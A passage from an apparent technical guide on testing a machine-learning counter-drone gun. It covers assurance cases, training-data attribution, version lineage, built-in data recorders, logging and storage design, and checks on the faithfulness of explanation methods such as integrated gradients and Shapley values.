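A tester can trace the fifteen-frame rule to a few lines of code and test those lines directly. The requirement that the gun must not engage crewed aircraft also depends on the classifier, and a tester can trace that part only to the network as a whole. The same weights help to recognise drones, gulls and aircraft, and another training run would spread these functions across the weights differently. Researchers can sometimes find units that respond to a feature such as wings, but showing that nothing else in the network affects the result is much harder.

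An assurance case bridges this gap with a structured argument that links claims to evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For the gun, the top claim might be that it will not fire on crewed aircraft at this base. No single test can support that claim, so the writer splits it into narrower ones: the classifier seldom scores aircraft as drones, the fifteen-frame rule filters out brief errors, and the operator stops any errors that remain. Each of these needs evidence, such as a trial report for the compressed file. The writer must also justify the split with a side claim, because the three narrower claims could all be true without covering every way the gun could fire on a crewed aircraft.

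The most useful part of the method is the search for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. Suppose the supplier argues that the classifier mistakes an aircraft for a drone in 1% of frames, so the chance of fifteen mistakes in a row is $0.01^{15}$, or $10^{-30}$. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the reasoning behind the claim. In this case, successive frames are nearly identical, so a glider misclassified in one frame will probably be misclassified in all fifteen, and the probabilities can't be multiplied this way. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a recording in which the gun selects a glider.

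Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. The buyer should probably give that job to someone other than the supplier. The method lets an approving official see which claims depend on which tests, and so which claims lose support when a new model makes a test out of date. It does not yield an overall probability that the gun is safe, because Bloomfield and colleagues regard how to combine confidence as a research topic and expect many cases to rest on qualitative judgement.

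### Training-data attribution

Testers sometimes want to trace a wrong score to the training photographs that contributed to it. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would change if the training set had lacked a particular photograph. The direct method is to remove the photograph, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but checking forty thousand photographs this way takes forty thousand training runs.

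Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this older statistical technique to neural networks in 2017. Let $f$ be the drone score that the model gives a gull, $n$ the number of training photographs and $L_i$ the model's error on photograph $i$. Removing that photograph changes the gull's score by roughly

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L_i$$

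The gradient $\nabla L_i$ lists how the error on the photograph responds to a small change in each weight, and $\nabla f$ does the same for the gull's score. The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the average training error, which measures how sharply that error rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A photograph affects the gull's score most when its error and the score both depend strongly on the same weights, and changing those weights raises the average training error only slightly.

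The formula is easy to check on an ordinary average, which is a model with one weight. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4. The formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the average by 1.2, and the true drop is 1.5. With thousands of numbers, the predicted and true drops would be almost the same.

The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. For a network with ten million weights, $H$ has $10^{14}$ entries and would fill about 400 terabytes, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is often untrue of deep networks. Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi found in 2020 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often poor for deeper ones.

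In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom came much closer with a method called MAGIC, which calculates the effect of each training example through the whole training process. Its predictions nearly matched the results of real retraining. But explaining each output takes at least as much computation as a training run, so the method is better suited to investigating one serious misidentification than to routinely checking thousands. Training runs on the same data can produce different models because their random seeds differ, so Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025 to predict how a change to the training data would shift the whole spread of outcomes, instead of the result of one run.

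The output gives a tester a list of training photographs that may have caused the model's decision. Suppose the top fifty for the gull include twelve photographs of gulls mislabelled "drone". The tester can retrain the model five times with corrected labels and five times with the old ones, using a different seed each time. If the gull's drone score is between 0.91 and 0.95 with the old labels and between 0.40 and 0.55 with the new ones (invented figures), the labels were very likely a cause. If the ranges overlap, the list may have been misleading.

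Attribution helps much less when the cause is a gap in the data, such as the lack of photographs of gulls against open sky, because it can rank only the photographs that are in the data. Counting the photographs by species and background would have revealed the gap with very little effort.

### An update to the gun's model

Suppose the supplier now adds 2,000 photographs of gulls against open sky and retrains the classifier. All the identifiers and figures below are invented.

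| Item | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | D7 | D8 |
| Labelling rules | L2 | L2 |
| Training code and settings | C5 | C5 |
| Training run, with its seed | R30 | R31 |
| Weights | W30 | W31 |
| Compressed file | Q30 | Q31 |
| Tracker and selection rule | T4 | T4 |
| Independent test set | I3 | I4, with 300 new clips |
| Test report | P30 | P31 |
| Approval | A30 | none yet |

Both cards also need new versions. The supplier changed only the photographs, but training can alter every weight, so every result that depends on the classifier describes the old model, which the gun will no longer run. If the commander asks whether this model version has passed trials in tonight's conditions, the answer is no, whatever the conditions, until testers repeat the work.

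The 2023 Department of Defense directive requires testing after such changes, with automated tools whenever feasible, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. New operating states need their own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A night mode would add an operating state, but the extra gulls do not.

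For the gun, testers should run Q31 on the test set and the independent set again, using the gun's own type of computer. They should recheck what a score of 0.90 means, because the new model's scores may run higher or lower than the old one's. They should then hold a few live trials to confirm that the new file works with the camera and tracker. The tests that feed made-up score sequences to the selection rule remain valid, since T4 has not changed. The operator trials also remain mostly valid, although the new model should select fewer gulls, and operators who rarely see a mistake may become less watchful.

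Twenty computers can replay ten thousand ten-second clips, about 28 hours of footage, in an hour and a half. Speed matters because the directive also requires tests to show that a weapon's algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data.

Testers should compare the versions clip by clip, because totals can hide new failures. Suppose the old model selected the drone in 950 of 1,000 clips and the new one selects it in 948. The new model may still miss 30 drones that the old one caught, and catch 28 that the old one missed. If 24 of those 30 are white drones against open sky, the supplier has fixed the gull problem partly by training the model to ignore drones that look like gulls. An enemy could exploit that weakness.

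If the new model fails, the base will need to go back to the old one, Q30. The Department of Defense manual tells test organisations to support ways of reverting to earlier versions, so the supplier should keep Q30 along with its test report and approval. If the base goes back to Q30, it should also restore its earlier precautions against shooting gulls.

Comparing fingerprints immediately reveals some missing links. If the paperwork for a gun lists Q31 but its log contains the fingerprint of Q30, the update never installed. If the fingerprint matches no entry, nobody knows what the gun is running, and the commander should switch it off. A missing link is harder to notice when test report P31 names W31, the uncompressed weights. Every field in the record is filled in and the documents are genuine, but nobody has tested the compressed file that is in the gun.

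## Record what happens between the sensor and the action

A lineage record can show that the gun runs the compressed file Q31 and which photographs were used to make it, but not what Q31 computed on the evening the gun shot a gull. To record that, the gun has to save its intermediate results as it works, such as the scores, the tracks and the count towards fifteen. Many of these exist for only a thirtieth of a second before the next frame overwrites them.

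Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect that people will be able to analyse most engagements by intelligent weapons only afterwards, because the weapons will act at machine speed and operators will trust them. They conclude that a weapon's models must support a recorded mapping from inputs to actions. The gun is slower than the weapons they have in mind, but its operator still has only four seconds. That may be enough time to stop a shot, but not to find out why the gun selected the target.

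### Cognitive instrumentation

Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles measure temperature, pressure and torque inside the machine. Cognitive instrumentation extends this practice to software. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) uses the term for any measurement of the internal states of the software modules that make a system autonomous. In the gun, these states include the drone score and the track number that the software gives an object.

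The Department of Defense guidebook of September 2025 divides the method into four parts. The first, embedded capture, uses tools inside the system to collect data in real time, both in tests and in operation. The second, data acquisition, covers what those tools collect, such as sensor readings, the world model and the steps that led to a decision. The third, visualisation, turns the data into something people can read. For example, a replay of the gun's film could draw a box around each object and show its drone score and count. In the fourth, manipulation, testers change the conditions and watch how the system's internal states change. They could paste the same gull in front of trees and then open sky to see whether the drone score rises.

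The method goes beyond logging because testers also change the inputs. A log can show that the gull scored 0.93 against open sky, but testers have to change the sky to learn whether it affected the score.

The guidebook lists the method's drawbacks but doesn't quantify them. The method needs specialised tools and expertise, and building the framework into a system can be expensive. The data may overwhelm the people who have to analyse them, and the measurements still may not make an AI component understandable. This is because, as Haugh, Sparrow and Tate explain, a complete description of a system's internal state is generally too complex to follow, while too few measurements can't support an explanation. Someone therefore has to find the smallest set of measurements that is sufficient.

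The guidebook also says that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation, and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI instead. The Institute for Defense Analyses was already using the term in 2018, so the Pentagon has had a recommended method for years but few tools to recommend for it. If a contract requires only "cognitive instrumentation", the supplier will probably record whatever is easiest, so the buyer should list the data that must be recorded.

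Some suppliers may offer a system that reports the reasons for its decisions. Haugh and colleagues call this promising but say that testers still need internal measurements to check the reports against what happened inside the software.

Testers who have no access to a system's internal data can try to infer it. Heiges, Khan and colleagues (2021) developed simulation-based methods that estimate an autonomous system's perceptions and behavioural states from external observations, without modifying the system. Such a method might infer which object the gun was following from the movement of its barrel. But a fall in the drone score from 0.97 to 0.91 causes no visible movement, so this is a fallback for buyers who failed to get a recorder.

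### Build the recorder in from the start

The Patriot air defence system shows the harm a missing recorder can do, although the system's fault was in ordinary code rather than machine learning. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot had no internal data recorder when the US Army deployed it in the Gulf War. US commanders chose not to use portable recorders because they believed a recorder could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them, and on February 11, 1991 the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the area the radar searched for an incoming missile had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running.

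The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count. The error was about one millionth of the running time, so it grew for as long as the system stayed on. The Army released corrected software on February 16. A Patriot became ineffective after running for about 20 hours, but officials did not use the Israeli data to work this out. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

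On February 25 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours. Its timing error had reached about 0.34 seconds, enough to shift the search area by 687 metres, and it did not engage an incoming Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the error. The recorders had supplied evidence of the timing error two weeks earlier, and GAO does not mention any shutdown caused by the recorders.

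In *Trustworthy Autonomy* (2020), Porter, McAnally and colleagues proposed that almost every autonomous military system should have a "built-in infrastructure for recording data" (BIRD). The system would record its inputs, internal states and outputs, and a secure pipeline would carry the data to storage, testers and developers. Security matters because an enemy who could read the data might partly reverse-engineer the weapon.

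The proposal calls for recording at least the inputs and outputs, but people can't do even that by hand. It would take too much labour, and human descriptions are too coarse. An observer might write "gull, clear sky, 300 metres" for two sightings that differ in thousands of pixels. If the gun scores one gull at 0.95 and the other at 0.40, its scores will look random to anyone reading the notes, even though the same pixels might produce the same score every time.

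A built-in recorder can also collect data that testers otherwise rarely see, from exercises and real missions. Porter and colleagues would use it to introduce dangerous functions gradually. A system would start with its least risky function, under supervision, and record what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, the gun could track objects for its first month with the trigger disconnected and log every shot it would have fired.

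They want the set of recorded channels to be adjustable. Early in testing, nobody knows which channels matter, so testers may need to record them all. After fielding, a core set may be enough until an update or an accident requires more.

According to the proposal, waiting until a system is mature "courts chaos". That warning is based on experience with other software-heavy programmes, not on a comparison of costs, but the engineering case for starting early is still strong. While the gun is being designed, a designer can add an output between the classifier and the tracker with a few lines of code. In a finished gun, the same change means repeating some of the tests the software has already passed. The computer may also have no spare processing time, and the housing may have no room for a larger disk. Sparrow and colleagues warn that limits on space, weight and power will sometimes restrict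 instrumentation, and they want programmes to plan it before formal development.

A recorder added late in development also can't recover the data from earlier stages. Sparrow and colleagues want developers to archive measurements throughout development, because trends across versions become evidence in the assurance case.

### What to log at each stage

Under Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense requires testers to collect data on how a system perceives its environment, processes the associated logic and carries out its tasks. The manual doesn't specify the fields. For the gun, the list could look like this:

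| Stage | What the gun logs | What a tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Image, capture time, exposure, camera faults | Whether the object was visible |
| Detection and scores | Position in the image, the three numbers before the softmax, the three scores | Whether the classifier was wrong, and by how much |
| Tracks | Track number, the detections joined to it, other possible matches | Whether two objects swapped tracks |
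| World model | Each change to an entry, with the time | What information the gun had at that moment |
| Options | Every object it could have engaged, including those it rejected | Whether there was a better target |
| Selection | The count, the threshold in force, the rule or score that decided | Why this object qualified |
| Operator | What the screen showed and when, every control pressed | Whether the operator had a real chance to stop the shot |
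| Versions | Fingerprints of the model, tracker and settings | Which test reports apply |

The numbers before the softmax contain information that the scores lose, but designers could easily leave them out because the two seem equivalent. The party balloon that produced −1, −4 and −5 got a drone score of 0.94, and a real drone that produced 6, 3 and 2 would get the same score. Only the original numbers show that the classifier found little evidence for any class in the balloon. Recording them adds 12 bytes per frame.

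When the gun faces several drones, the log needs to include the targets the gun rejected. If the gun fires at a drone that is drifting away while another closes on the fuel store, a log of only the chosen target shows a correctly identified drone and a valid selection. A tester needs the entry for the second drone to see that it was in the gun's world model but ranked lower.

Sparrow and colleagues say that testers need to measure both what the sensors deliver to the perception software and how the world model changes as a result. A tester with only a record of the world model would see the gun's entry for a drone at 117 degrees, but not whether the camera had shown one there. The recorder can save space by storing each change as it happens and a full copy of the world model every few seconds.

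The recorder also has to log sensor failures. Otherwise, ten seconds with no detections could mean either an empty sky or a disconnected camera. The EU's rules for crash recorders in cars, published on EUR-Lex, require the recorder to store a failed sensor's failure state, and the gun needs the same rule.

The log should record what the operator's screen displayed rather than the command to update it. If the display froze for three seconds, a log of commands would show that the operator had the gun's full four-second window, when the operator had only one second.

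### Clocks, sampling and triggers

The camera, the gun's computer and the operator's console may each have their own clock. Suppose the operator presses the stop control 3.9 seconds into the veto window, but a software fault keeps it from working and the gun fires at 4.0 seconds. If the console's clock is 0.2 seconds fast, the combined log puts the press at 4.1 seconds. An investigator would conclude that the operator was too late and that the gun worked properly.

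An ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day, so the gun has to synchronise its clocks continually. The Precision Time Protocol, a standard method for computers on a local network, can keep them within about a microsecond of each other on suitable hardware. The log should include the measured difference between the clocks, because synchronisation can fail unnoticed. Attaching the camera's frame number to every entry also helps, because a tester can then match a score to the image that produced it even if a clock is wrong.

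Each entry should record the time of the event. If software adds the time only when it writes the entry to disk, a busy disk can make a score appear to come after the selection it caused.

How often to sample depends on what the rules use. The gun's selection rule checks every frame, so the log must record a score for every frame. Suppose a drone scores above 0.90 for fourteen frames, drops to 0.89 for one, and scores high for another fourteen before it disappears behind a hangar. The gun is right not to select it. A log that keeps one frame in three has a two-in-three chance of missing the dip. It would then show almost a second of high scores with no selection, and the rule would appear to have failed. Quantities that change slowly, such as the camera's temperature, need only one entry a second.

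Images take up far more space than scores, so designers often save them only around important events. The EU rules define "capture" as buffering data in temporary storage that the recorder continuously updates. When a trigger occurs, the recorder copies the buffer, including the seconds before the trigger, to permanent storage.

Regulators of driverless cars have had to decide how many seconds of recording to keep. The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A correction to the draft proposed requiring images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The window varies by event. For rollovers, the UN working group on recorders agreed on 2.5 seconds before and 0.3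 seconds after (GlobalAutoRegs, *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, 2026).

A recording that starts seven seconds before the shot would cover a clean engagement by the gun, which takes about four and a half seconds from the first high score. It would miss a gull and a drone swapping tracks ten seconds before the shot. Recording from fifteen seconds before the shot to five seconds after it would be safer.

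The choice of trigger matters more than the length of the window. If only a shot triggers the recorder, the gun will save no images of the drones it failed to engage. The buyer can add triggers for every selection, every veto, and every count that passes ten and then resets. But the base most needs to know about drones the gun never detects, and all of these triggers depend on detection. A drone that the classifier scores at 0.05 from start to finish sets off none of them.

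The recorder could also save one randomly chosen minute of every hour, which would give testers a sample of the sky that doesn't depend on the classifier. It could keep the last ten minutes in its buffer too, so that anyone who has just seen a drone get through can press a button to save them.

### How much storage the gun needs

The gun's camera produces colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with three bytes for each pixel, 30 times a second. Uncompressed, that comes to

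$$1920 \times 1080 \times 3 \times 30 = 186{,}624{,}000$$

bytes a second, or about 187 megabytes. A day of it fills 16 terabytes. A gigabit network cable carries at most 125 megabytes a second, so the gun couldn't even send the video to the command post over one. The recorder has to be at the gun.

The classifier's internal values take up much less space. Suppose its second-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers of four bytes each for every image. For one track, the total is

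$$1024 \times 4 \times 30 = 122{,}880$$

bytes a second, or about 123 kilobytes, roughly 1,500 times less than the video.

The table compares these with three other choices. Its figures are based on a log entry of 64 bytes per frame, a classifier that receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, and compressed video at one megabyte a second. These values are all invented, and the daily totals are for a gun that follows one object all day.

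| What the gun saves | Per second | Per day | What a tester can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, count and track number | 1.9 kB | 0.17 GB | When and why the rule selected the object, but not what the object was |
| 1,024 internal values | 123 kB | 10.6 GB | The final scores, and which training photographs looked similar to the model |
| The small image the classifier received | 369 kB | 32 GB | What the object looked like, and every step inside the classifier |
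| Compressed video | 1 MB | 86 GB | What was in the sky, including objects the gun missed |
| Uncompressed video | 187 MB | 16,100 GB | The whole process from the camera onwards, including why the gun missed an object |

The internal values are of limited use. A tester can use them to repeat the classifier's last step and confirm the score. The tester can also search for training photographs that produced similar values, and might find that the unidentified object most resembled drones against open sky. But nobody can tell from the 1,024 numbers alone whether the object was a gull.

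The small image takes three times as much space but is much more useful to a tester, because anyone who has it and the file Q31 can run the classifier again and calculate the internal values in every layer. The original values for one frame a second, which take about 4 kilobytes, are still worth saving to check the replay. If the laboratory's values differ from the gun's, the replay is not reproducing what happened.

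Compressed video is good evidence for human reviewers, but it is poor input for replaying the model because compression discards fine detail, and a distant drone may be only a few pixels wide. A classifier that gave a drone a score of 0.91 in service could give it 0.86 in the replay, and the tester would not know whether the classifier or the compression caused the difference.

The gun's recorder could combine these choices by saving the scores and small images all the time, and uncompressed video only for the 20 seconds around each trigger and for one random minute an hour. With 50 triggers a day, the video would take about 456 gigabytes a day and the scores and images about 32, which together is 3% of the space that continuous uncompressed video would need. The ten-minute buffer takes another 112 gigabytes, which the recorder keeps reusing.

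### Recording can change the gun's behaviour

The American commanders who left their recorders off had a reasonable worry. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that observing a running system usually slows it somewhat, and that limiting this slowdown matters most when the monitoring software stays in the fielded system.

At 30 frames a second, the gun has 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Suppose the classifier and tracker take 28 milliseconds, and the software then spends another 8 writing the log before it accepts a new image. The total is 36 milliseconds, so the next frame arrives while the computer is still busy. If the gun discards that frame, it processes only 15 frames a second. Fifteen frames in a row then take a second instead of half a second. Objects also move twice as far between the images that the tracker compares, so the tracker may be more likely to mistake one for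 another. The logging would therefore change when the gun fires and, occasionally, what it fires at.

Recording internal values can also alter the scores. Software that prepares a model for a small computer often merges neighbouring layers into one operation, so the values between them never reach the main memory. To record those values, engineers may have to keep the layers separate, which slows the model and can change how it rounds numbers. The differences in score are usually tiny, but a change from 0.899 to 0.900 is enough to change the rule's result.

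Designers can avoid most of the delay by giving the recorder its own processor and a direct copy of the camera signal. If the recorder still falls behind, it should drop log entries and note the gap rather than delay the gun. Testers can then feed the gun the same footage twice, once with the recorder on and once with it off, and compare every score, selection and delay.

The gun should use the same recorder settings in service as in its trials. If testers use a full recorder and the supplier removes it before delivery, they will have tested a slightly different weapon. Switching on extra channels after an accident also changes the weapon slightly, so testers should repeat the comparison before the gun goes back into service.

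### Systems without separate stages

Most of the log depends on the gun having separate processing stages, which a single network that turns pixels into firing commands would not have. Porter and colleagues say it is unclear what to record for such networks beyond the first input and the final output, because nobody knows in advance which internal values matter. They add in a footnote that more research is needed on what to record in systems trained by reinforcement learning.

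A recorder can still save enough to repeat the decision. It needs the exact input, the model's fingerprint and the output. If the network carries memory from one frame to the next, the recorder also has to save that memory at the start of each clip. Otherwise, a tester would have to replay everything since the gun was switched on. Some policies, the decision rules that reinforcement learning produces, choose actions partly at random, so the recorder has to save the random numbers too.

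The logged output should include the actions that the policy didn't choose. Suppose a policy decides which of five drones to shoot first and gives them probabilities of 0.46, 0.44, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If the log contains only the chosen drone, a tester can't distinguish this near tie from a clear preference. Some training methods also produce a second network that estimates how good the outcome will be, which suppliers often discard after training. If the gun kept running this network and logged its estimates, testers could see when the expected outcome suddenly got worse, but not why the policy chose its action.

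A supplier can train a single network to produce readable labels, such as "drone, 300 metres", alongside its commands. These labels make the log look like that of a gun with separate stages, but the network may not use them when it chooses an action. It could label an object "bird" and still give the command to fire. In the original gun, the selection rule gets information about the object's class only from the scores, so the logged scores must be the ones it used.

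Porter and colleagues therefore favour modular designs, in which each part passes on results that people can read. A modular design may perform less well, since a single network can use details that those results leave out. But the buyer can combine the two approaches in one weapon. If the policy that ranks the five drones receives tracks and classes instead of pixels, a tester can at least check whether those tracks and classes were correct.

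## Explain a decision and check that the explanation is true

The gun's recorder may show that the model gave a gull a drone score of 0.93 for fifteen frames in a row. An investigator with the saved images and the model file can repeat every calculation behind that score and still not know whether it came from the shape of the wings or the open sky behind them. Several methods can be used to explain the score, but they can give different explanations for the same image. The investigator therefore has to check each explanation for faithfulness, which is how accurately it identifies what caused the output.

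A faithful explanation may look worse than an unfaithful one. If the classifier reacts to open sky, a faithful picture will highlight the sky, and most people will think that is a mistake. A picture that highlights the wings will seem sensible to them even though it is wrong. Testing whether explanations help operators requires separate trials with people. All the figures for the gun in the examples below are invented.

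### Gradient maps and integrated gradients

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how much the drone score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For an output $f$ and a pixel value $x_i$, the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures this. The gun's classifier receives 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values. Software can calculate all their gradients in about the time it takes to run the classifier a few times, and it then shows the pixels with the largest gradients as the brightest.

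The map can miss a cause when the output is already at its maximum. A much simpler classifier, for example, might add a sky signal $b$ to an edge signal $s$ and cap the total at 1. For the gull, $b$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 0.5, so the total is well above the cap. A small change in either signal leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank.

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy in 2017 called integrated gradients. The software starts from a reference input $x'$, often a black image, turns it into the real input $x$ in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way:

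$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, both signals start at zero. The output rises until halfway, when the total reaches 1, then stays flat. The sky signal therefore contributes $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and the edge signal contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The contributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the reference, which is 1 here.

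The answer depends on the reference. If testers start from a picture of empty sky, with $b = 1$ and $s = 0$, the output is already 1 at the start and both contributions are zero. If the reference is black, black pixels in the input image get no credit, so the map will leave out the body of a black drone even if the classifier depends on it. Testers should name the reference they used and try more than one.

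### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a classifier, the players are parts of the image, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in the set $S$ are visible. If $N$ is the set of all parts, part $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

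This is the average rise in the output when part $i$ becomes visible, over every order in which the parts could appear. Suppose the classifier's "drone" score before the softmax is 0 when testers hide everything, 1 when they show only the gull, 2 when they show only the sky, and 4 when they show both. The gull adds 1 if it appears first and 2 if it appears second, so its average is 1.5. The sky adds 2 if it appears first and 3 if it appears second, so its average is 2.5, which is 62.5% of the total output of 4.

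Calculating Shapley values for two parts takes only four runs of the model. Treating all 4,096 pixels as separate parts would take $2^{4096}$ runs, a number with more than 1,200 digits, so testers group pixels into regions or estimate the average from a sample of orders. They must also choose what replaces a hidden region. The classifier may react to the replacement itself, such as a black patch or a patch of noise, and the Shapley values will include that reaction.

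### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Suppose darkening the sky by 20% lowers the gull's score from 0.93 to 0.899, just under the gun's threshold. The investigator can confirm this by running the model on the edited image, which makes counterfactuals the easiest explanations to check.

However, if testers put no limits on the change, the search will usually find a useless one. A score $p$ of 0.93 corresponds to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, of 2.59, and a score of 0.90 to 2.20, so the change only has to lower the log-odds by 0.39. Suppose each of the 12,288 pixel values can shift the log-odds by just 0.01 over its full range. Then it is enough to move every value by 0.0032 of that range in whichever direction lowers the score. That is less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels, which is too small to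 see. The counterfactual is true, but it doesn't help a commander who wants to know how the gun responds to gulls. Testers should limit the search to changes that could really occur, such as different light or a different background.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers build to predict and explain the decisions of a more complex one. They might run 1,000 images through the gun's classifier, record the outputs, and fit a short set of rules to them, such as "if an object has straight edges and no curved outline, it is a drone". LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, instead fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a single image.

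Suppose the rules match the classifier on 960 of the 1,000 images, and the other 40 are all gulls against open sky. Agreement is 96%, but the rules are wrong about the cases that matter. Even perfect agreement would not show that the rules and the classifier use the same feature. If every drone in the collection has straight edges and is in open sky, a rule about edges will predict the output of a classifier that uses only the sky.

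### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to predict a particular fact from a model's activations, the values the model computes internally. The gun's recorder can save 1,024 activations for each image. If a probe can correctly predict from them whether the background is open sky, the gun's classifier has kept that information.

Probes can succeed for the wrong reason. With 1,024 values per image and only 1,000 images, a simple weighted sum can nearly always fit any labels, including random ones, so testers have to measure the probe's accuracy on new images. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang recommended that researchers also train a probe on deliberately meaningless labels for comparison.

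A classifier may also carry information that it never uses. To check whether it uses the information about sky, testers can alter its internal values until the probe no longer detects sky, then run the rest of the model. If the gull's drone score falls from 0.93 to 0.50, while random changes of the same size leave it near 0.93, the classifier was using that information.

### Tests of faithfulness

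Testers can check any explanation the same way, by deleting the features it marks as important. If a map that highlights the sky is accurate, blanking the sky should lower the gull's score more than blanking a random area of the same size. A score of 0.41 with the sky blanked, compared with 0.88 with random areas blanked, would support the map.

But a half-blank image looks like nothing in the training data, so the blank patch itself may have lowered the score. To get round this, Sara Hooker and colleagues at Google proposed in 2019 deleting the same features from the training images and retraining the model. By this test, several popular explanation methods were no better than picking pixels at random. However, retraining produces a different model, so the test measures what a model can learn from the remaining pixels, which may not be what the original model used.

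Another test is to replace a model's learned weights with random numbers. A map that reflects what the model has learned should then change a lot. Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the output. In a separate test, they trained models on shuffled labels. When they randomised the later layers, maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed. The method worked much like an edge detector, which outlines the object whatever the model has learned. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the activations of a late layer to mark the regions that matter most to the model's output.

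Later work explained some of these failures and weakened the case for the test. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf showed mathematically in 2020 why many methods of the guided kind ignore a network's later layers. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues found that uninformative maps can score well on the test, since a map of pure noise also changes every time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a method works, though failing is still a reason to distrust it. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently complex models, integrated gradients and Shapley-based methods can do no better than guessing at how a model will respond when a feature changes.

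The most direct way to test an explanation method is to give a classifier a known reason for its decisions. Testers could add a small grey square to the corner of every drone photograph in a copy of the training set, train a classifier on that copy, and confirm that the square alone raises the drone score. A faithful method should then highlight the square. Testers also need to run the method on a classifier trained without the squares, to see how often it highlights that corner anyway.

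Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2022. The methods they tested were ineffective when the user did not know the planted cause in advance, especially if it left no distinct mark, as with a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to a planted cause in models that did not use it. An investigator trying to find out why a weapon killed a gull usually does not know the cause in advance either.

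### Radar classifiers that recognised the background

Radar research has a well-studied example of a cause that nobody planted. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the main benchmark in this field for more than 25 years, and classifiers now score about 99% on it. Part of that score comes from clutter, the radar return from the ground around the vehicle. The clutter differs slightly between vehicle types, and the differences are the same in the training and test images. Researchers first warned about this in 2004.

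Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how well a classifier can identify vehicles that have been removed from the images. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image to zero in both the training and test sets, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern image network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

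| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The position of the blank square could have revealed the answer, since vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the centre. Shaya checked this by training a network on the position alone, and it reached only 5.2%.

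This is a deletion test with retraining, so it shows what a network can learn from the background. On MSTAR, a network reaches 98.5% accuracy from the vehicle alone, so the first two rows can't show which cue a network uses when it has both the vehicle and the background. The last row is better evidence, because accuracy in new scenes rises by 8 points when the network is trained and tested without backgrounds. The network trained on whole images was therefore very probably relying on backgrounds that no longer matched.

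Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight trained networks relied on background clutter, without retraining them. They divided each MSTAR image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, replaced every combination of these regions with random noise, and used Shapley values to calculate each region's contribution. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the network that relied most on clutter.

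Li and colleagues then found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the clutter's varies between classes, in the same way in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, clutter's share fell, which confirms that the ratio was part of the cause. The larger networks still relied on the texture of the clutter.

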